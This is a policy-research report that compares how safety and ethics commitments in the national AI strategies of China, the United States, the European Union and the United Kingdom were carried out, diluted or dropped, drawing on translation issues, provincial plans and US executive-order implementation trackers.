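# Whether safety commitments in national AI strategies survive into implementation: China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

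## What the strategies promised and how a promise reaches practice

A national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy sets out what a government wants from AI and what it plans to do about it over the next several years. Most of a typical strategy concerns growth, such as research money, computing power, skills, and adoption by companies and public services. It also contains promises about safety or ethics, such as making AI trustworthy, writing ethical guidelines, or setting up a body to test dangerous systems. In this report, a commitment is any statement in a top-level strategy that the government will do something for the safety or ethics of AI.

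The people who write a strategy seldom carry it out. Ministries and agencies break it into tasks in work plans. Research funders issue funding calls, which invite scientists to apply for money to study stated subjects. Standards bodies write technical specifications, and legislatures and regulators write binding rules for companies. A promise can lose its deadline, budget or original meaning at any of these handovers, and nobody is obliged to announce the change.

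Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* against treating these documents as interchangeable. A statute may create a duty but leave later rules to specify how it works. A strategy may allocate resources without giving anyone enforcement rights. Voluntary guidance may be more detailed than a law yet carry no penalty for companies that ignore it. The researchers therefore score each government's whole portfolio of documents instead of its most famous one, but their scores cover only the written text.

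### China

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Its central safety promise, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI." Under the plan, China would have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020. By 2025 it would have the beginnings of a legal and ethical system, along with "AI security assessment and control capabilities", and by 2030 a more comprehensive legal and ethical system.

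The economic goals in the same list are more specific. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. A failure to meet one of these targets is much easier to see than a failure at "initially establishing" ethical norms in "some areas".

The State Council gave some details later in the plan. It promised a code of conduct for people who design AI products, a system for tracing responsibility, faster work on safety law for self-driving vehicles and service robots, and supervision of algorithms from design to results. It also promised testing methods and a platform for security certification. The Ministry of Science and Technology was to house an implementation office. Officials had to split the plan into tasks with responsible units and schedules, and assess progress every year. Research money would come through a new AI megaproject,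 the National Key Research and Development Plan and the National Natural Science Foundation.

Other ministries wrote their own work plans. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan for the AI industry. DigiChina's *Translation* notes that the plan contained some concrete metrics for measuring progress.

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued the second top-level document, the "AI Plus" Opinions, to provincial governments and central ministries. It is mainly about adoption, with targets of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Safety appears in the last two of its fourteen points, neither of which has a deadline. In the thirteenth, the State Council promised to refine AI laws and codes of ethics and to improve the systems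 for security assessment and filing (registration with the authorities). In the fourteenth, it promised to guard against opaque models, hallucinations (false output presented as fact) and algorithmic bias, and to build "risk warning, and emergency response systems". The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates the work, and each region and ministry is to adapt it to local conditions.

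Neither document is a law. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an entry in a database of Chinese legal texts, classifies the 2017 plan as "Government policy". The plans carry weight inside the state because officials answer to the State Council. Companies' duties come instead from statutes and from the regulations of bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. National technical committees write the standards, many of which are voluntary.

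### Why anquan complicates the comparison

Chinese has one word, anquan (安全), for what English divides into "safety" and "security". In a note, the translators of the AI Plus Opinions define safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm, and say they chose between the two at their own discretion.

The fourteenth point of the Opinions appears in English as a point about "security capability", but its subject is hallucinations and bias, which an English-speaking researcher would file under safety. Elsewhere in the document, the same word, anquan, covers workplace safety, disaster rescue, policing and control of cyberspace. The 2017 plan uses the word just as broadly. Its section on AI "security supervision" opens with national security and the protection of secrets, then moves on to employment, social ethics and whether people can interpret what a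 system does. Another section, on public anquan, concerns the state's use of AI to protect order, including through biometric identification and police products, rather than the protection of people from AI.

Differences in how often "safety" and "security" appear in two English translations may reflect the translators' choices. The translation of the 2017 text describes AI as "safe, reliable, and controllable" on one page and "secure and controllable" on another, almost certainly from the same Chinese adjective. The only dependable way to detect a real change of meaning is to read the task attached to the word and identify which harm an official is supposed to prevent, and to whom.

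English-speaking governments can also move from one sense to the other, but in English the drafters have to change the word, so the shift is visible in the text.

### The United States

American commitments come mostly from executive orders, written instructions from the president to federal agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 in February 2019. Its text in the Federal Register, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contains five principles, the fourth of which is to "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies" while protecting civil liberties and privacy. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and rule-making, 180 days to write a memorandum on how agencies should approach AI regulation. The memorandum was meant to uphold civil liberties and reduce barriers to the use of AI, two aims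 that could conflict. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, had the same 180 days to plan federal work on standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems".

Under the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), federal agencies must follow nine principles when they use AI, one of them "Safe, secure, and resilient", and should keep the means to switch off systems that perform badly. Compliance is unusually easy to check because each agency had to list its AI uses every year, publish the list as far as the law allowed, and write a plan to fix or retire any system that broke the principles. However, the order has large exclusions: defense and national security systems, research, and AI inside common commercial products.

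President Biden went further in October 2023 with an order that Trump revoked in January 2025. The first of eight principles in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is that AI "must be safe and secure". Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming, a structured search for flaws in a system, often by people acting as attackers. The Department of Energy had the same period to plan tools for testing whether models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. OMB had 150 days to issue guidance to agencies, including minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety.

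The current US strategy document is America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Trump commissioned that January in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). Prabhakar and colleagues count more than 90 actions in it. The plan opens with a race for "global dominance", according to excerpts annotated by researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It also contains safety commitments. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats investment in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. Interpretability means working out how a model arrives at its output, and robustness means that the model keeps working when someone tries to break it.

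The encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan* lists the agencies' tasks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is to start a program on those three subjects with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST. NIST and CAISI are to publish guidelines that help agencies evaluate AI systems, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year.

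In the United States, a strategy's promises pass from the White House to OMB, whose memoranda bind agencies, and to NIST, whose AI guidance is voluntary for companies. The science agencies issue the funding calls. Congress is outside this chain but controls the money. Executive Orders 13859, 13960 and 14110 each make the work "subject to the availability of appropriations", so a president can assign a task that Congress never funds.

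### The European Union

The EU's first Coordinated Plan dates from December 2018. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted it over six months with member states, Norway and Switzerland. The main text, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists an "appropriate ethical and legal framework" as one of three pillars. In the more detailed annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the Commission and the member states committed themselves to AI that is "ethical and secure by design", to "clear ethics guidelines" based on expert work, and to a review of existing law where needed.

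A group of outside experts was to draft the guidelines. According to EUbusiness, the first draft was due by the end of 2018 and the final version in March 2019. The European Commission then launched a pilot phase in 2019 to test the guidelines in practice.

Much of the plan depended on the member states and on decisions not yet made. The Commission encouraged every member state to adopt a national strategy by mid-2019 and let each decide its form, contents and governance. It could raise its own AI research spending to €1.5 billion for 2018–2020, but the plan's figures for later years depended on laws, work programmes (the EU documents that contain funding calls) and annual budgets that did not yet exist. The Commission and the member states agreed to monitor progress every year.

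In April 2021 the Commission published a revised Coordinated Plan together with its proposal for the AI Act. The plan kept the language of trustworthy AI and included actions meant to make AI work for people and society. The legal promises moved into the proposed act.

Unlike the other documents here, the AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds companies directly. As Prabhakar and colleagues summarize it, the act bans certain practices and puts duties on the providers of high-risk AI, meaning systems in listed uses such as recruitment or inside regulated products. Those providers must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and monitor performance after sale. Developers of general-purpose models have documentation duties, with more duties for models that pose systemic risk. Much remains for others to write, including the European standards bodies' harmonised standards.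 Companies that follow those standards are presumed to comply. Lawmakers revised the dates for several high-risk duties in 2026. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement.

### The United Kingdom

The Commission's 2018 list of member states with AI strategies included the UK. The UK published its ten-year National AI Strategy in September 2021, after leaving the EU. In it, ministers promised a governance system that would encourage innovation and protect the public, and a white paper on regulating AI. They also said they took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence whose aims diverge from human ones, a subject that most strategies of the period did not discuss.

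Its successor began as a set of recommendations from Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom ministers had asked for a plan. The commitments are in the UK government's official reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which tabulates a response and delivery date for each recommendation. Clifford's twenty-third recommendation was to support and grow the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Ministers agreed, adding that they would consult on legislation to protect people from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models, and that the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". The delivery date given is spring 2025, but it is unclear whether this covers the statute, the consultation or only the institute's funding.

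The rows on regulators are more mixed. Government departments were to work out what AI skills their regulators would need and to stress "safe AI innovation" in their guidance to regulators. But ministers wanted regulators to report each year on how they had promoted innovation, and did not ask for similar reports on safety.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) writes most of the plans and has a unit that tracks delivery. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, issues funding calls, and the British Standards Institution publishes national standards. Existing regulators apply the law in their own sectors.

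| | Work plans | Funding calls | Standards | What can bind developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Central ministries, provinces | Science ministry, National Natural Science Foundation | National technical committees | Statutes; regulations, many from the internet regulator |
| United States | OMB and individual agencies | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Department of Energy | NIST, private standards bodies | Acts of Congress, agency rules under them, state laws |
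| European Union | Commission, member states | Commission, national funders | European standards bodies | AI Act and other EU law, national law |
| United Kingdom | DSIT and other departments | UK Research and Innovation | British Standards Institution | Acts of Parliament, regulators' rules |

### Why a strategy creates no duties for developers

None of the strategies appears in the last column of that table. Strategies do not bind developers. If the State Council promises controllable AI, or the Commission promises ethics by design, a company that builds something uncontrollable or unethical breaks no rule until a legislature or regulator turns the promise into one. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes the American plan as "nonbinding policy goals", and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* similarly marks it as applying mainly to government.

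Citizens cannot enforce the promise either. Each of the three executive orders ends with a paragraph stating that it creates no right enforceable against the United States in court, so if an agency misses a deadline, the remedy is political.

Executive Order 14110 comes closest to an exception. AGORA's entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, also describes it as mainly for government, which is accurate for most of the text. But Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training runs, how they protected their model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and the results of red-teaming. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

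The order's legal force came from the Defense Production Act, through which Congress authorizes the president to direct industry for national defense. The order started the process, but the Secretary still had to act before any company was required to report. The general point therefore holds, but a strategy can reach developers quickly when its author can use an existing statute.

### Five outcomes and how to tell them apart

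What happens to a commitment after publication falls under one of five headings.

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Operationalized | A responsible body had a deadline and either money or binding text, and there is public evidence that it did the work |
| Diluted | The commitment survives with a narrower scope, a weaker verb, a later date, or voluntary force in place of binding force |
| Redefined | The word survives with a different meaning, as when "safety" comes to mean national security or content control |
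| Dropped | The government repealed or withdrew the commitment, or left it out of the plans that succeed the strategy |
| Unverifiable | Officials report the work as done, or never mention it, and there is no public evidence either way |

A commitment that is never mentioned again counts as dropped if a later plan covers the same subject, and as unverifiable if nobody ever published a document in which it ought to appear. A weakened commitment counts as diluted even if an agency carries out the weaker version in full. Each verdict needs a date, because a government may carry out a promise for two years and then repeal it.

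The first test is also less demanding than it sounds. If an agency publishes a promised guideline on schedule, the commitment counts as operationalized even if nobody reads the guideline. The test does not measure whether the work made AI safer, which is much harder to establish.

Failures are easier to find when a government publishes more. Executive Order 13960 required agencies to publish their inventories, so outsiders can see when one is missing. The State Council ordered annual assessments of the 2017 plan but did not commit to publishing them. A higher number of documented failures in the United States than in China could therefore mean that American agencies performed worse, or only that outsiders could check them. Commitments that cannot be verified should not be counted as either failures or successes.

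### What each kind of evidence can detect

The easiest method is to compare a strategy with the work plans written under it. This works well for finding commitments that have been dropped, been given a weaker verb or changed in meaning. It does not show whether anyone did the work. It may also make a commitment look abandoned when it isn't, because an agency can continue a task that its latest plan does not mention.

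Audits of assigned tasks fill that gap. An auditor takes a list of requirements, asks the agency for proof that it met each one, and records what proof exists. This works best where the strategy has numbered tasks, named officials and deadlines, as the American orders do. It works badly for a goal like "ethical and secure by design", because the auditor would first have to decide what counts as completion. Progress reviews by parliaments and independent auditors can assess vaguer goals, but they rely more on the reviewer's judgment. A ministry's review of its own work is weaker evidence than either.

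Funding calls show whether a government that praises safe AI also offered money for research on it, which is evidence of its priorities. But calls are hard to classify by title. A call for "trustworthy AI" might fund work on preventing dangerous behavior or on a more accurate crop sensor. A call also records only an offer of money, and the projects that win it may be about something else.

Records of standards and regulations are the best evidence of legal force. They have dates, version numbers and scope clauses, so a delay or a narrower scope is hard to hide. They do not record whether companies comply.

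The history of an institution or a proposed law can show changes that a single document does not. A safety institute may keep its staff but lose its purpose, or a bill may appear in successive legislative programs without ever reaching a vote. Seeing such changes takes years of records, and the most recent commitments, made in 2025, have less than two years of them.

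## Comparing the wording of strategies with the plans below them

To compare a strategy with the plans below it, a researcher finds a passage in the strategy, looks for its counterpart in a lower-level plan and records what changed. Much of the result depends on choices the researcher makes before reading the documents.

Researchers have to choose which documents to include. Searching titles for "artificial intelligence" misses a hospital regulation or a research-ethics rule with one relevant paragraph, while searching for every document that mentions AI returns thousands, most of them useless. Researchers also have to choose a coding scheme, the list of categories into which they sort passages. Some fix the list in advance and others build it as they read. They can then count how often a term appears, or record only whether a theme is present. They can also classify policy instruments, the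 means a government uses to get something done, such as bans, subsidies and training courses. This takes longer than counting words but is more informative about commitments, since the phrase "AI ethics" can refer to a binding code or a seminar.

People who code the same passages also disagree. Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) measured how much in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, using pairs of earlier and later Chinese government directives, each about a paragraph long. Experts decided whether both directives governed the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one. Two experts independently labeled 119 pairs. They agreed on whether the policy was the same for 88% of the pairs, and on the full label for 76%. After correction for chance, agreement on the full label was 0.53, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

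Reversals were the easiest to recognize, because the later document usually contains an explicit repeal. Continuation, broadening and narrowing were much harder to tell apart. In 20 pairs, both experts chose one of these three, but they chose the same one in only 7, about what guessing would produce. Narrowed commitments count here as diluted, so a finding that a government dropped a commitment is considerably more reliable than a finding that it diluted one, at least when the text is the only evidence.

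### The 2017 plan in China's provinces

China is a good place to try the method because the State Council left much of its 2017 plan to the provinces. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018. Provincial and local governments accounted for 59% of China's public spending on science and technology in 2015–2016.

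For *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh collected 580 provincial policy documents from 2017 to 2022. They searched two Chinese policy databases for titles containing "artificial intelligence" and checked provincial websites when the databases had no results. They then compared the national plan with the provinces' AI plans, using categories chosen in advance: Xi Jinping, defense, international competition, national security, and links between civilian and military industry.

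| Term | National plan of 2017 | Provincial plans together |
|---|---|---|
| International competition or competitiveness | 14 | 11 |
| National security | 8 | 4 |
| Defense | 11 | 14 |

The figures of 8 and 4 understate the gap on national security, because the 8 comes from a single document and the 4 from the plans of up to 24 provinces. Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Gansu and Heilongjiang used none of the three terms. When Anhui's officials wrote about competition, they meant competition with other Chinese provinces.

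Khanal and colleagues found that mentions of defense come mostly from provinces with large military industries, such as Shaanxi, Jilin and Sichuan, which wanted to sell AI to that sector. The word had a different meaning in these provinces' plans than in Beijing's, so a count alone would wrongly suggest that defense was an exception and had carried over from the national strategy. Provinces also do not run foreign policy, so it is hardly surprising that they write less about foreign rivals than the cabinet does.

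The provinces' economic targets add up to more than the national ones. The State Council set a target of RMB 150 billion for the core AI industry by 2020, while the provincial targets for that year sum to about RMB 432 billion. Beijing's target of 112 billion and Shanghai's of 100 billion together exceed the national figure. For 2025, the provincial targets sum to 704 billion, against a national target of 400 billion. Only about half of the 31 provinces set usable targets, so a complete total would be higher.

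The RMB 432 billion total is less reliable than it looks. Beijing, Zhejiang, Chongqing and Hubei had set targets only for later years, so the researchers used growth rates to estimate figures for 2020. Beijing did not publish its plan until May 2023. Shanghai's figure covers "important" AI industry, which may not match the national definition of the core. Without these five, the total is RMB 142 billion from eight provinces. That is still nearly the whole national target, even without Beijing and Shanghai, so the provinces were enthusiastic, but they did not publish 2020 targets worth three times the national one.

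The second half of the study examines why provinces responded differently. It uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a technique for samples too small for ordinary statistics. Each province gets a score between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to a group, such as "provinces with strong AI companies". The technique then identifies combinations of conditions that reliably accompany an outcome. The study tested four conditions: the strength of local companies, the strength of universities and research institutes, income per person, and political authority, measured by a province's ties to members of the party's Central Committee.

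They also tested four outcomes: whether a province adopted a long-term plan citing the national one, how quickly it did so, how many AI policies it issued, and how many of five classes of instrument it used. The classes are authority (permitting, banning or requiring something), incentives, capacity (such as training and grants), symbolic measures and learning. No single condition was necessary for any outcome. Provinces tended to adopt a plan if they had strong universities, or if they had both strong companies and political authority. Those with strong companies, political authority and weaker universities tended to adopt one quickly. Seven provinces had no plan by May 2023.

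I would lean less on these results than on the term counts.

In the worked example for speed, Anhui publishes its plan 623 days after the national one, but the two dates given are about three years apart. One table shows Shandong using four of the five classes of instrument, but another gives it a breadth score of zero. Breadth is also only a count of classes, so a province could score well by using all five to promote its AI companies, and a ban on a dangerous system would add no more to its score than an awareness campaign.

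Khanal and colleagues counted mentions of national security (*guojia anquan*) and defense, so they left out every other use of *anquan*, including the 2017 promise of "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI. None of their categories covers model safety, ethical norms, algorithmic bias, testing or responsibility for harm. The fall from 8 mentions to 4 shows that provinces had little interest in the State Council's geopolitical aims, but it is not evidence that they abandoned safe AI.

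### Ethics passages in provincial plans

There seems to be no published count of ethics passages in provincial AI plans, and the closest substitutes are poor. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, analyzed the provinces' outlines for the 15th Five-Year Plan in *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026). The outlines mention "artificial intelligence" more than 1,400 times, or about 45 times per province. The newspaper reported that 27 provinces plan high-quality datasets, 23 plan to strengthen or optimize computing infrastructure and 17 are focusing on models and algorithms. It gave no figure for safety or ethics, but a journalist writing about growth had no reason to count such passages, so the outlines may well contain them.

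According to the article, Ningxia and Chongqing set a binding target for new computing infrastructure to get at least 80% of its power from renewable sources. Provinces can evidently write firm, measurable limits on AI development into their plans when they want to. A comparable safety target might set a minimum share of public AI systems that must pass a test before use.

Chang and colleagues trained a language model on the experts' labels until its labels matched theirs about as well as the experts' labels matched each other. They then ran it on some 66,000 pairs of AI-related directives from 1980 to 2024. The model detected a change of direction in 9.7% of pairs where the later document was national, 7.6% where it was ministerial and 1.6% where it was provincial. These shares exaggerate the difference between levels because most pairs concerned unrelated policies. Among related pairs,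 roughly half of those at the central level showed a change, compared with a quarter of those in the provinces.

Provincial officials mostly repeat earlier policy, so they are more likely to have copied ethics passages than deleted them. Khanal and colleagues also suspect that some provinces "copy and paste" the national plan to show loyalty. Copied text is therefore weak evidence of what officials intend. The changes are also weak evidence about safety, because those classed as broadening include both larger subsidies and stricter duties. This evidence is not enough to verify what the provinces did with the ethics commitments of 2017.

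### Ethics and safety across national strategies

Comparisons between countries cover ethics. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies from 205 states and found that 95 had published one. They excluded documents that they could not obtain or that were not in English, then coded 74 national strategies, including updated versions, and 3 regional ones.

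Faveri and Bhasin divide each strategy into "policy design elements", which are goals (what the government wants to achieve), approaches (the instruments it will use) and principles (the standards it intends to uphold along the way). They built the codebook while reading the strategies, then reread every strategy and copied out the sentences that supported each code. The final data record only whether a code is present or absent, so a chapter on ethics counts the same as a single sentence.

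| Element | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research (approach) | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI (principle) | 68 |
| Building national capacity (goal) | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader (goal) | 59 |
| Legislative and regulatory efforts (approach) | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights (goal) | 23 |
| National security (goal) | 15 |

Nearly every government endorses ethical AI, but well under half propose laws or regulations to achieve it. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language without substantive commitments. Many of the strategies may be guilty of this, but the numbers are not enough to prove it, because a government with strong existing laws has less need to promise new ones.

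The results on safety are more limited. The codebook includes "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks", but Faveri and Bhasin do not discuss totals for either. They do report that mentions of reliability and explainability rose after 2020. Another code, "Ensure Safety and Security", combines safety with security, so it cannot show whether a government replaced one with the other. Faveri and Bhasin recommend adding AI safety frameworks to the codebook in future work.

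Faveri and Bhasin also compared EU member states with the European Commission. Member states and the Commission agree on economic aims and regulation, but the Commission puts more weight on diversity and inclusion than most member states do. However, Faveri and Bhasin treat a 2025 Commission plan as the EU's current regional strategy. Most national strategies in the sample are older than that plan, so the member states that wrote them cannot have ignored its wording.

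Reviews of national strategies can reach different results depending on whether they count mentions of human rights or goals. Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2020), in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights*, read the strategies of 29 states and 2 regions and found that a majority mentioned human rights. Six years later, Faveri and Bhasin found human rights among the goals of only 31%. Some of that difference comes from the samples, as the earlier one had no African strategies and only one from Latin America. But a strategy can also easily mention human rights without making them a goal. Most mentions in the 2020 review were brief, and few governments explained how they would protect those rights, though the same documents were often quite detailed about investing in research and developing talent.

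### Successive strategies in the United States and the United Kingdom

A strategy and its successor come from the same level of government, so comparing them avoids one weakness of the Chinese study. The American texts of 2023 and 2025 show the sharpest changes.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading aim | AI that is "safe and secure" | "Global dominance" | Safety loses first place |
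| Developers of the most powerful models | Must report training runs and red-teaming results | No such duty | Dropped |
| NIST guidelines | For safe development and red-teaming, within 270 days | For agencies that evaluate AI systems, with no deadline | Diluted |
| Help with building weapons | Energy Department to plan tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats | CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks | Kept, as national security |
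| Equity | Civil rights among the order's subjects | NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework | Dropped |

Safety work that overlaps with national security survived best, while the concern with discrimination fared worst. In the same instruction to NIST, the White House also asked it to remove references to misinformation and climate change. The 2025 text reverses the earlier position on this group of harms, which makes it one of the easier judgments in the table.

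A search for the word "safety" would miss the strongest new passage, which covers interpretability, control and robustness, all central subjects of technical AI safety. A reader who relied on that search would wrongly conclude that the government had lost interest in the whole subject, when it had lost interest in only some parts.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the later text. The 2023 document is an order that instructs agencies, while the 2025 one is a plan that recommends actions, so we should expect the plan to contain fewer deadlines. The portfolio method of Prabhakar and colleagues reduces the problem. It would add the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding set of principles on matters such as discrimination, privacy and access to a human alternative, to the earlier side. It would also add NIST's voluntary risk framework, which remained in place after the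 change of president, and the states' own laws to the later side. The comparison would still show a drop in federal ambition, but a less complete one than the two documents alone suggest.

The British wording on the most advanced AI became more concrete. In 2021 ministers only acknowledged a long-term risk, but by January 2025 they had tied their concern to the AI Safety Institute and a consultation on legislation.

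The wording of the safety commitment became weaker for everyday uses of AI. In 2021 ministers promised to protect the public as well as encourage innovation, but in 2025 they wrote of "safe AI innovation", and the reporting duty covers only innovation. Regulators kept their existing legal powers to protect people, so the weaker wording does not necessarily mean weaker protection.

In February 2025, a month after publishing the second of these two texts, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that even a careful comparison of the texts would not show.

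### What word counts miss

A term can stay in every document without having any effect. Bradley and colleagues give the example of "human-centric" AI, which governments rarely define. It might mean that people's rights come first, that a person stays involved in each process, or merely that policy should be about people. A government could keep the phrase through several strategies while moving from the first meaning to the last. The researchers add that some governments may write about human rights mainly to make a strategy look legitimate.

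A government may care about a principle that its AI strategy leaves out. Interviewees told Bradley and colleagues that some European governments omit human rights from their AI strategies because they assume all policy already rests on those rights. Australia and Malta put their principles in separate ethics documents, which the researchers also read because counting only the strategies would have scored both countries too low.

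A duty can also continue under a different name, so a search for the old terms can wrongly suggest that it was dropped. After the 2023 order, the Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices for government AI that it labeled "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". Its replacement memorandum of April 2025 uses neither label but requires minimum practices, including testing before use, for "high-impact AI".

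In China, a duty may appear in a document that a search for AI plans would miss. Khanal and colleagues found more than 6,000 local policies that mention AI in their text, but only a little over 500 with AI in the title. Such a search could also miss relevant national rules. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* shows that officials based their measures for reviewing AI research partly on the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. A province could apply those measures without mentioning ethics in its own AI plan.

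Some passages disappear from later plans because the government has done what they promised. In its 2021 strategy, the British government promised a white paper on regulating AI, which ministers published in March 2023, so there was no reason to promise it again in 2025. Comparing only the two strategies would not distinguish this completed task from an abandoned one, so a missing passage has to be checked against what the government published in between.

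Other passages disappear and come back. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese authorities repeatedly added a regulation on protecting minors online to their legislative plans and took it out again before adopting it. A researcher who compared a plan that included the regulation with a later one that omitted it would have recorded it as dropped.

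## Whether US agencies carried out their assigned tasks

Researchers use an implementation tracker to check whether agencies carried out American executive orders. They split an order into separate requirements, usually wherever the word "shall" appears, and record the responsible agency and the deadline for each. Then they look for public proof that the agency did the work.

Some requirements are much easier to check than others. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, sorted them into three types. Time-boxed requirements have a deadline, such as a report due within 90 days. Open-ended requirements call for a definite product but set no deadline. Ongoing requirements, such as an instruction to consider AI when planning research budgets, have neither. The researchers gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the evidence was ambiguous.

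### The mandates of 2019 and 2020

Stanford first released the study in December 2022. It covers Executive Orders 13859 and 13960 and the AI in Government Act of 2020, in which Congress ordered guidance and staffing plans for agencies' own use of AI. The researchers found 45 requirements in the three texts and, in October and November 2022, looked for evidence that agencies had implemented them. They could verify "fewer than 40 percent", and their detailed results are worse than that phrase suggests.

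| | Implemented | Could not be confirmed | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 58% | 16% |

The "implemented" and "not implemented" headings in the original table are swapped. As printed, the table gives the act of Congress the best record, but the text explains that agencies met none of the act's four deadlines. The text also gives the number implemented as 11, but 27% of 45 is 12, and subtracting the other two counts from 45 also leaves 12.

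More than half of the requirements therefore could not be verified, and only about one in six had definitely failed. In the executive orders, requirements with a deadline and a specific product did better than the rest. NIST put one such commitment into practice by publishing its plan for AI standards in August 2019, six months after Trump ordered it. OMB also wrote its memorandum on regulating AI, but about 16 months late.

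Congress asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue a memorandum by October 2021 on how agencies should buy and use AI, including how to reduce discrimination. OMB issued one in March 2024, more than two years late.

Lawrence and colleagues also followed two requirements through individual agencies. The first required agencies with regulatory powers to publish an AI plan by May 2021, listing their legal authority over AI and any rules they intended to make. By November 2022, five of an estimated 41 agencies had done so. The researchers made this estimate themselves because nobody would tell them which agencies the requirement covered. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions. The five published plans include the Department of Energy's, which said "None" in every section. The Department of Transportation,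 which regulates aircraft and cars, had not published a plan.

The second requirement was the annual public inventory of AI uses. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 76% had no uses in any published inventory. Some may have had no AI to report, and the instructions did not make clear whether agencies without AI had to file. But inventories were also missing for 57% of the 37 largest parent agencies and nearly half of the agencies already known to use machine learning. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported in its inventory that it had no AI uses, though an earlier government-commissioned study had found at least one.

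The researchers blamed vague instructions and a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leaders. Congress has since made the inventories a legal requirement, and they have grown a great deal but still have gaps. *AI Tools Speed Up Compliance and Research Tasks in US Federal Agencies* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete inventories at most agencies.

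### Executive Order 14110

Biden's October 2023 order had clearer tasks and more deadlines. The Stanford researchers split it into 150 requirements. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* describes their stricter standard of proof, under which they marked a requirement as implemented only if they found evidence separate from the White House's own fact sheets. They marked a requirement as in progress if an agency had done part of the work or if the work had no natural end.

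| | Due | Implemented | In progress | Could not be confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 90 days | 21 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| After 180 days | 69 | 49 | 11 | 9 |

The White House reported that all of these requirements were complete. At 180 days, the researchers could fully confirm 71% of them. They could not fully confirm the other 29%, but this does not show that the White House was wrong. The confirmed share was still far higher than in 2022, when the same group could confirm only 27% of requirements, some of them more than three years old.

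The examples in Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) give some idea of how safety tasks compared with other tasks at 90 days, although the published summaries do not break the totals down by subject.

| Task | Subject | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report on their most powerful models | Safety | In progress; the Commerce Department gave no details of what companies reported |
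| Agencies assess AI risks to critical infrastructure | Safety | The Department of Homeland Security released no detailed information |
| Transportation Department sets up a working group and seeks advice on safe AI | Safety | None beyond the White House fact sheet |
| Pilot of a shared computing resource for researchers | Research | Implemented, with a website, 10 partner agencies and 25 outside partners |
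| Government hires more AI specialists | Hiring | In progress; new hiring powers, but the number of hires was unknown |

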